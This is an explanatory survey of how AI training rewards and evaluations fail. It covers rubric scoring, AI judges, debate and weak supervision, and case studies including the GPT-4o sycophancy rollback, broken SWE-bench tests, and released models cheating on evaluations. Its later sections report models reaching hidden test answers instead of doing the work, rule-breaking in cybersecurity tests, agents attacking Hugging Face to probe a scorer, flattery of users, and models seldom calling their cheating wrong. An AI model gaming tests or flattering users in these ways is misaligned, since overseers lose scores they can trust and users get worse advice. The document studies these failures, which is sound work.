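In a preliminary version from March 2026, Mertens and colleagues found broad and gradual progress, using over 3,000 tasks and more than 17,000 ratings. They found the same in the July version, which used 6,648 tasks, 41 models and over 60,000 ratings. In that version, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 50% at least average and 27% superior. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' rate of sufficient answers rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

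The title refers to two ways models could improve. If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, each new model suddenly becomes able to do tasks that were slightly too long for the last one, like a wave breaking. If success falls gently, each new model does somewhat better on everything. Mertens and colleagues measure how steeply success falls with the slope of a logistic curve. Their slope is −0.27, so a success rate of 60% drops to about 53% when tasks become ten times longer. With the slope of −1.08 that they give for METR's mostly technical tasks, it would drop to about 34%.

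Some of this difference may come from the referees. Suppose workers accept 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If models' true success fell from 90% on short tasks to 10% on long ones, the share that workers accepted would fall only from 75% to 35%, making the curve look much flatter than it is. Mertens and colleagues find that errors in the reported length of tasks would have to be implausibly large to explain the gap. They think a more important reason may be that METR's tasks have definite right answers, while most office work does not.

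Comparing different kinds of work is a more useful way to test for transfer. If training with checkers helped only checkable work, models should do better on computing tasks than on others. They gave acceptable answers to 56% of computing and mathematical tasks, compared with 61% of teaching tasks and 64% of office support tasks. Legal tasks had the lowest rate, at 50%. Newer models also improved by similar amounts in most kinds of work. But the computing tasks took people an average of 20 hours and the office tasks about three, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

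The laboratories' bet predicts broad improvement, and the period includes the first models that owed much of their skill to RLVR. But those models also had better training text, more preference data and other design changes, any of which could have helped with office work, and the survey can't separate these causes. In addition, the survey's prompts contained all the information the models needed, and workers judged a written answer, not its consequences. A worker can accept a plan for a sales campaign that would lose money, so high ratings don't resolve Patel's doubt about slow outcomes.

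### Progress that a verdict can hide

A pass/fail verdict can hide steady progress. Suppose a piece of work is acceptable only if it meets ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 50%, about 0.1% of attempts are acceptable. The share rises to 3% at 70%, 35% at 90% and 74% at 97%. Someone who tried each new model and checked only whether the result was usable would see years of failure and then a sudden success, although the models had been improving throughout.

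So a task may look impossible to check only because current attempts are so poor. If every attempt fails nearly every requirement, even a detailed list of requirements won't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. The same list can become useful a few years later, when models meet half of it.

Acceptance rates can hide progress that shows up in maintainers' reasons for rejecting code. METR reports that maintainers accepted nearly the same share of changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many changes went from failing the tests to having only poor style or structure. The next Claude model in the comparison then improved mainly on style and structure.

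Partial credit does not always make results look better. When METR also counted changes that the maintainer judged at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, the scores were still about half of what the tests indicated. The two rejected research papers can't show a trend, since both came from the same model. An earlier trial of that model without extended reasoning had produced worse papers, which suggests some improvement short of acceptance but does not indicate how soon a model would write an acceptable one.

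Measuring partial progress also requires someone to list what good work involves. Maintainers can do this for a change to their own project, down to the documentation and formatting. It is much harder to list what goes into deciding when to abandon a research idea and start again, which is where Kirgis and colleagues' agents went wrong.

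## Experiments: AI judges, rubrics and assisted raters

A rubric, or list of what good work involves, can also supply rewards. A language model checks an answer against each item, and the score is the share of items met, so one expert's rubric can be used to score thousands of attempts. Rubrics are one of several ways to get more use out of scarce human judgement. A model can also judge answers without a rubric, point out mistakes to a human rater, or learn from a supervisor weaker than itself.

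### A ladder of supervision

Yang and colleagues sort these methods by what people still have to supply while training goes on:

| Level | Source of the scores | Example | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A human answer or judgement for each task | InstructGPT's rankings, or an answer key | A new answer or judgement for every task |
| L1 | A reusable evaluator that applies human standards | Reward models, AI judges, rubrics | Preferences, principles or criteria |
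| L2 | Evidence other than human evaluation | Agreement among a model's own answers, or the result of a game | Most tasks and environments |
| L3 | Any of these, on tasks that change as the model learns | A model that writes new problems for itself | Broad goals, limits and a starting point |
| L4 | Scores, tasks and model that all adapt together | An idealised loop | Intent, safety limits and independent oversight |

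The ladder measures continuing human work, not reliability. A mathematics problem with an answer key is at L0 even though a program scores it, because someone has to write an answer for each new problem. In RLHF, the raters' comparisons are at L0 and the reward model is at L1.

Methods higher on the ladder introduce new kinds of error. One L2 method has a model answer the same problem several times and rewards each answer that matches the most common one. If ten of 16 answers make the same mistake and the other six are right, training rewards the ten and makes the mistake more common.

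### AI judges

Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic developed the best-known early replacement for human raters. In *Constitutional AI*, they wrote a short list of principles and had a language model choose which of two answers better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human judgements of harmfulness, but people still judged helpfulness. Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found the new one less harmful than models trained with human labels for both qualities.

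Lee and colleagues at Google (2023) compared AI and human labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). On a summarisation task, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the model before this training 71% of the time. For the model trained on human labels, the figure was 73%. People checked the gains in both studies, but the tasks were ones that people can judge fairly well.

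Newer judges write out their reasoning before scoring. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a judge with 32 billion parameters to score answers from a policy with 1.7 billion. They sampled 16 answers per problem from the policy, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each one right or wrong. The judge received a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label. No person labelled these answers, though people had designed the tasks and trained the larger model.

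The policy improved more with this judge than with a conventional reward model or a rule-based checker. The gains were largest on problems whose answers are hard to compare by rule because one formula can be written in many equivalent forms. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the judge had to be considerably stronger than the policy and had to be trained on the policy's own answers. They confirmed the gains in mathematics against known answers, but relied on other AI judges for the results on open-ended requests.

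A separate experiment in the same paper shows how badly a fairly accurate judge can fail. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same hard-to-compare problems with three verifiers, all of which had the correct answer to compare against:

| Verifier | Agreement with human labels on disputed cases | Average test score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 13.3 |
| Rule-based program | 6.0% | 16.3 |
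| Small model trained for checking | 82.7% | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 31.8 |

The disputed cases are 168 answers on which the rule-based program and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. The program's accuracy on them is low because of this selection, since only one of the two could be right and o3 was right about 94% of the time. The program still helped training slightly, but the small verifier damaged it, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 12.5% to 0.4%.

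Random errors at this rate should only slow learning, according to Rad and colleagues' equations. The collapse looks more like the result of the policy finding a kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts. About 17% of the disputed answers that the small verifier approved were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B. On a different training set with mostly numerical answers, all three verifiers produced similar results.

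Using an AI judge where a computer could run a test can also produce a weaker model. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, turned programming problems into conversations and kept those of suitable difficulty for training. The trained model averaged 34.0 across three benchmarks when program tests decided which trial solutions were correct during this selection, and 25.0 when an AI judge decided. The starting model averaged 21.0.

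### Turning a request into criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) extended reinforcement learning to questions without a checkable answer by giving each prompt its own rubric. A model writes the rubric using an expert's answer or a strong reference answer, and a judge scores the policy's attempts against the rubric.

Suppose a landlord asks for an email telling a tenant that the rent is going up. The rubric has four criteria, and the policy can either leave out the procedure for objecting or try to explain it:

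| Criterion | Leaves the procedure out | Explains it well | Explains it badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 120 words | Met | Met | Not met |
| Gives the new rent and the date | Met | Met | Met |
| Explains correctly how to object | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Stays polite | Met | Met | Met |
| Share met | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If the policy explains the procedure well in 40% of its attempts and badly in the rest, including the explanation earns an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. Leaving it out earns 0.75 every time. Partial credit therefore trains the policy to leave the explanation out, so its emails are never complete. All-or-nothing scoring would favour including it, because that would earn an average of 0.40, while leaving it out would earn 0.

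But all-or-nothing scoring provides no training signal when every attempt is incomplete. Suppose that in a group of eight emails, six meet two criteria and two meet three. With partial credit, GRPO gives the two better emails an advantage of +1.73. Two fully correct answers in a group with six wrong ones get the same advantage, so the update doesn't reflect that the two better emails are still incomplete.

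A compromise is to scale down the score of any incomplete answer. If the score is halved, leaving the procedure out earns 0.375 and trying it earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55. One version of the method in *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) includes such a scaling factor.

Their main experiments use the plain average. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, and a separate model judged the policy's answers item by item. The test was IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check, such as length limits and required keywords. Training with the AI judge raised the policy's score from 73.9% to 85.0%, and training with the exact program instead raised it to 88.9%. These scores are measured against ground truth, although IFEval's requirements are simpler than those for good legal advice.

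The smaller of the two AI judges was more reliable when it judged each rubric item separately. When it gave one verdict on a whole answer, it accepted 48% of correct answers and 34% of incorrect ones, a difference (Youden's J) of only 0.14. When it judged individual items, it accepted 87% of those that were met and 28% of those that weren't, a J of 0.59. Averaging over items also cancels some of the remaining errors, provided they are not all in the same direction.

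Dash and colleagues then varied the source of the checklist and the judge. These are the IFEval scores after 200 training steps:

| Checklist | 20-billion-parameter judge | 120-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the policy before training | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The true requirements | 85.9% | 86.6% |

Training on the exact program reached 87.2% at the same point, 3.2 points higher than training with the larger judge and R1's checklists. About 2.6 points of that gap came from flaws in the checklists and 0.6 from errors in judging, so a person would have helped more by improving the checklists than by correcting the judge's verdicts.

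### When the score outruns the writing

Training on a fixed rubric for creative writing soon stops improving the stories. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories, using a rubric and a judge in the style of *Rubrics as Rewards*. The training score climbed nearly to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against those of the starting model stopped improving within a few hundred steps. When they trained on a single criterion, such as character development, performance on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined.

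Their remedy is to change the target before this happens. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones split the rest equally, so with five criteria each earlier one gets one eighth. A frozen copy of the starting model compares stories in pairs on each criterion, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Comparing two stories is easier than scoring one out of ten, and repeating what worked earlier isn't enough to keep a high score, because the competing stories improve too.

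To check this result, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, presented in no fixed order. They preferred the trained model's story to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The evidence that the method is better than ordinary rubric training comes only from AI judges, because the annotators did not compare the two.

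The method also raised scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria, by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for ordinary rubric training. This is weaker evidence of better medical advice because a model applies the grading criteria, and Motwani and colleagues built their 13 training criteria from the benchmark's own rubrics. They still had to specify the rubrics by hand, and they leave discovering criteria automatically to later work.

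Another proposal, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on a template that satisfies a fixed list. When Motwani and colleagues tried random omission as one of their comparisons, it raised the win rate over the starting model from 57.5% to 65.7% on one set of story prompts but lowered it from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

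A rubric score can mislead because the judge credits a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. In the rent example, the judge might tick the third criterion for an email that only says the tenant may object, or the email might meet all four criteria but also threaten eviction, which no criterion covers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these faults by scoring trained models with a panel of three strong judges. A stronger training judge greatly reduced the first fault but did not fix the second. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The panel contained only AI models, so the experiment doesn't show which model human readers would prefer.

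### What AI judges prefer

Researchers can detect some biases in AI judges by changing something that should not affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, swapped the order of two answers and found that GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in only about 65% of cases. They also padded answers by repeating existing points in different words. Two of the three judges they tested rated the padded version higher over 90% of the time, and GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time. Asking for a verdict in both orders, now a common precaution, cancels the bias toward a position but not the bias toward padding.

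*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study how the policy comes to exploit them. It reports that rubric training can encourage a model to develop habits such as flattering the user, praising its own answers and writing at needless length.

Li and colleagues found a bias that is harder to remove with a simple precaution. They took strong published research papers, removed a section such as the introduction, and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then judged the sections. In direct comparisons, they preferred the model-written section to the original 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When they used rubrics a model had generated for each section, the model-written version won every time.

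The rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, and gave a section points for covering them. A good introduction leaves most of these for later, so the human author lost points for sensible omissions. The models wrote what Li and colleagues call a "mini-paper", which met more of the criteria.

They fixed the rubrics using existing expert writing. A model revises the instructions for generating rubrics until the published section scores higher than the model's version because of its quality, not because of superficial signs that a human wrote it. The policy then trains on the new rubrics. After each round, they look for criteria on which the policy still falls short of the experts and repeat the training.

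The training had to be repeated. After one round, the policy scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, where the human original scores 10. On the next set of rubrics it scored 7.0, down from 10.4 before training. A second round brought the score on that set back to 10.4. The policy reached 9.6 on a third set, which it had never trained on.

Training on story writing lengthened the model's sentences, a side effect that the rubrics did not detect. The model's average rose from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. Adding a small program that compared sentence length, punctuation and similar features with those of the human text lowered the average to 20 and left the rubric score unchanged.

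The evidence from people is encouraging but slight. In blind comparisons with the starting model, the researchers preferred the trained model's versions of sections from their own papers by 16 to 2 and its stories by 19 to 1. Independent readers would be a better test, because the researchers had designed the method and knew what it was meant to improve. The study also assumes that published expert sections are better than the models' versions. That is plausible for selected papers and prize-winning authors, but a rubric trained to separate human from machine writing could partly be measuring differences in style.

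### When judge and policy share their errors

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the policy. If a model has learned that a tenant has 14 days to object, when the law allows 30, it will write the error and then approve it as a judge. Dash and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which one model both writes and judges the answers, and training updates both abilities at once. The model can raise its reward by writing better answers or by judging more leniently, and nothing in the training favours better answers.

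The judge became more lenient during training, until it answered yes to nearly everything. Over 400 steps, IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% while the reward rose. To prevent this, Dash and colleagues also trained the model on examples with known verdicts and penalised approvals on answers that had failed overall. With these changes, accuracy reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a small gain compared with what a stronger, separate judge achieved.

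Freezing the judge prevents it from becoming more lenient during training, but does not give it any knowledge that the policy lacks. Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge and saw no improvement. Motwani and colleagues also used a frozen copy, but their model's stories improved. Comparing stories in pairs accounted for much of the gain. When they scored each story separately instead, the win rate over the starting model, as judged by another AI model, fell from 73.9% to 55.7%. On the health conversations, though, separate scores raised results by 13.4%, almost as much as comparisons did, so comparisons probably don't fully explain why the two groups' results differed.

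Using a judge from another company does not guarantee independence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, after adjusting for their accuracy. Judges favoured models whose errors resembled their own, and more capable models tended to have more similar errors.

### Critiques that help a human rater

A model can help a human rater by pointing out possible mistakes and leaving the verdict to the person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. Raters who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters who worked alone, including flaws in summaries that people had written to be misleading. The models could also recognise some bad answers but not explain what was wrong with them, so a critique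 may leave out a flaw that the model has in some sense detected.

OpenAI applied the idea to code in 2024 with CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, which gave the researchers known errors for training and testing the model. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers.

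The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Suppose 10 of 100 programs have a bug, and a critic flags eight of those but also 20% of the 90 sound ones. Then 18 of its 26 flags are false. A rater who trusts every flag will reject a lot of good code, and one who checks them all may save little time. In McAleese and colleagues' tests, people working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they contributed mainly by removing the critic's mistakes.

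### Experiments with debate

A lone critic has no opponent to expose its false alarms, and debate is meant to provide one. Most debate experiments use reading questions with known answers. The debaters can see a long passage, but the judge sees only their arguments and the quotations they choose. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong.

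In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) used people as debaters and judges. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

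These judges lacked information rather than ability. An accurate quotation helps a great deal when a judge cannot see the passage, but not when the judge cannot follow the mathematics. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., DeepMind, 2024) included mathematics, programming and logic questions on which the AI judge was simply weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on these questions too, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer unaided.

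Real disputes also involve judges who already have an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people assess claims about COVID-19. Accuracy was about 10% higher when two AI advisers debated than when people consulted a single adviser, though people who began with sceptical views benefited less.

Few of these experiments train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, which would reinforce any trick that persuaded the judge. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) did so in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, and their AI judge became slightly more accurate as the debaters learned to win. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy, which fits Wen and colleagues' finding that models trained on approval became more misleading when they argued unopposed. The result is encouraging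 for debate, but it comes from reading-comprehension questions and an AI judge.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

All of these aids try to improve the scores. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how far a strong model can get with poor ones. This is the experiment that Leike describes, in which a small model labels examples for a larger one. Its measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

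(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is the same strong model after training on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student's score is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, meaning it has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A score of zero means the student is no more accurate than its supervisor.

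On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 performed at about the level of GPT-3.5. The training included an extra term that let GPT-4 keep its own confident answers where they conflicted with the labels. On predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, plain training on weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on people's recorded preferences. The experiments scored the models against correct labels, or in the chatbot case against those recorded preferences.

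The weak labels show the strong student which task to do, and the student uses what it already knows to do it better than the examples show. This works less well if the student can also learn to predict its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's, because the text they train on is full of human errors. Goel and colleagues report that the student gains more when its errors differ from its supervisor's, and that these differences are shrinking as models improve.

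### Letting a model write the tasks

In every method so far, people choose the tasks. At L3 on the ladder, the model also chooses the tasks, and Li and colleagues tested how well an agent can do this. They asked Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create sets of ten research tasks, with instructions, reference solutions and grading criteria, and to revise them over ten rounds. A good set had to be difficult but solvable. AI judges checked each version for validity, because an agent rewarded only for difficulty could write impossible tasks.

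When the agent chose its own subject, it produced tasks that were far too easy. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the revisions, scored 98.0 out of 100 on them. The score fell to 83.1 when a person told the agent, in one sentence, to test whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' objections. It fell to 65.9 when the agent was given detailed instructions and a hand-picked collection of sources. On a second subject, research ideas that had already failed, the same detailed help lowered the score less, from 90.7 to 84.4.

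The unaided result comes from a single run, and no person confirmed that the harder tasks were better. The AI judges did catch serious faults, including notes in the task files that gave away the answers and a source whose saved copy was only the home page of a public health school.

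## Deployed systems: when the score is met and the work is bad

Most of the failures described so far happened in experiments, but in April 2025 one reached ChatGPT's users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on Friday, April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

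### Ratings from users

OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes in the update together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

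Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose, for example, that the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.58. A second change that also shifts 20% of the weight to user approval would look just as safe on its own. With both changes, user approval has 40% of the weight, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64.

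The update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets before its release, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who liked it. Such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training, so they could confirm that users liked the answers but not that the answers were good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though their job didn't explicitly include looking for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

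The testers, who spend a lot of time with each new model, had noticed something that didn't show up in users' quick ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton favour, since users would have had time to see where the advice led, but a user could be happy with flattery for months.

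OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and hold back models with behaviour problems even when users liked them. In August 2025 it reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than the latest GPT-4o. In preliminary measurements on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't show which repair worked, because GPT-5 was a new model. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, describes a backlash from users who found GPT-5 stiff and robotic compared with GPT-4o. Training on those users' ratings could well bring back some of the old behaviour.

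Public leaderboards rely on similar votes. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names from voters and converts the votes into Bradley-Terry scores. In August 2024 its operators added a term for style:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + γ × (style of A − style of B))

Style means length and formatting, such as headings and lists, and γ measures how much style affects votes between models of equal strength. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini, a small model, dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment may remove too much, because a longer answer is sometimes more useful.

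A company can also tune a model to appeal to voters. In April 2025 Meta entered a conversational version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, where it reached second place with long, chatty answers full of emoji. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Style may not explain the whole drop, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. But in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, training on Chatbot Arena votes raised people's approval while accuracy barely changed.

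### Tests that reject correct code

Each problem in SWE-bench comes from a fault that developers reported and fixed in an open-source project. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix. Its change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, mostly taken from the developers' fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

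By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 problems, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. In 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description never mentioned.

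In one problem, a diagram tool must read the type hints in Python code. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which the description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Another problem's description mentions only one missing root in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other faults that the original developer fixed at the same time.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard. Still, 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all of them and solved the rest would score 83.6%, so the record of 80.9% was already close to what a good programmer without inside knowledge could expect to score.

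Some models had information that the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter named edit_only, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some fixes or problem statements from memory. A model may therefore score higher because it has seen more of the answers.

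If developers trained on tasks like these, a test that rejected every correct solution would only waste attempts. A test that accepted only a few correct solutions, for reasons unrelated to their correctness, would do more harm. Suppose six of eight attempts fix the fault, but only one happens to use the function name that the tests require. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38. The five other correct solutions get the same penalty as the two wrong ones, and the model learns to guess or remember names.

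### Tests that accept incomplete code

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated those tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

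OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, with faulty tests or instructions. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%. The best models scored ten points more, so they must have passed many broken tasks.

Some of those passes probably came from tests that check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix succeeds. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents and a researcher. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models also passed by copying solutions from the projects' recorded histories, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro for that reason.

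A loose test can train a model to leave work out. Suppose a function should handle ordinary files, empty files and damaged files, but the tests include only ordinary ones. A solution that handles only ordinary files earns the same reward as a complete one, and it is shorter and less likely to contain a mistake. If it passes the tests 80% of the time and the complete version passes 60%, training favours the incomplete version.

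Loose tests are also harder to find, because nobody has a reason to investigate when a solution passes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it would have missed most loose tests. In METR's comparison, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. This suggests that tests often leave out something important, though the maintainers also rejected changes for poor style.

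### Reward hacking in released models

An incomplete fix can pass a loose test by accident. A model can also look for a way around the test. METR (2026) observed this in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tasks, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of doing the work. METR detected such cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

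Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. The result, the length of task that the model completes half the time, depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
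| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The usual rule may give too low a figure, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that best distinguish strong models. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR discloses that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication, and says the review didn't change its conclusions.

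The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, gives models cybersecurity tests in which they must find hidden text inside a simulated system without breaking set rules. AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked attempted to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Each rate has a margin of error of about three points, so the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI used a language model to detect the attempts and warns that it may have missed some.

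More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than less capable ones. AISI infers that the details of a model's training matter a great deal, but it did not vary the training to check. METR believes the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. Asking a model about its conduct is not a reliable check, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

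In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seem to have done this mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

### A habit that spread

Training can also spread a habit beyond the tasks on which it earned a reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and the increase continued with GPT-5.4. OpenAI noticed that 66.7% of the mentions came from a personality called Nerdy, which users could select and which produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers. Nerdy therefore had about 78 times as many mentions per answer as the rest of ChatGPT.

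OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets its staff checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same prompts. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of goblins became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers to prompts that didn't ask for it.

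Training on a model's own writing can strengthen such a habit. Developers often train later models to imitate selected answers from earlier ones, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

Mentions of goblins are easy to study because a program can count them. This case shows that a developer who finds a faulty reward may also have to look for its effects in other tasks and later models. It cannot show whether cheating spreads as the mentions of goblins did.

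### Repairing the score

A program accepts any answer that meets its written conditions, and a person may approve one because it is pleasant or convincing. An engineer can read a faulty test, correct it and run it again on every stored attempt. Users' ratings are harder to correct, because someone who liked flattering advice would probably like it again. To correct them, developers need other judges or evidence of how the advice turned out.

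Reading the tests does not guarantee that they are sound either. Three engineers had reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and at least 82 of the 500 were still faulty. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark instead of repairing it. It now recommends having experienced developers write new tasks specifically for testing models, because the tests in open-source projects were meant to check one change. It also expects AI agents to make audits cheaper. On SWE-Bench Pro, engineers gave reasons that overlapped with those of an agent-based process for 74% of the faults that process had labelled.

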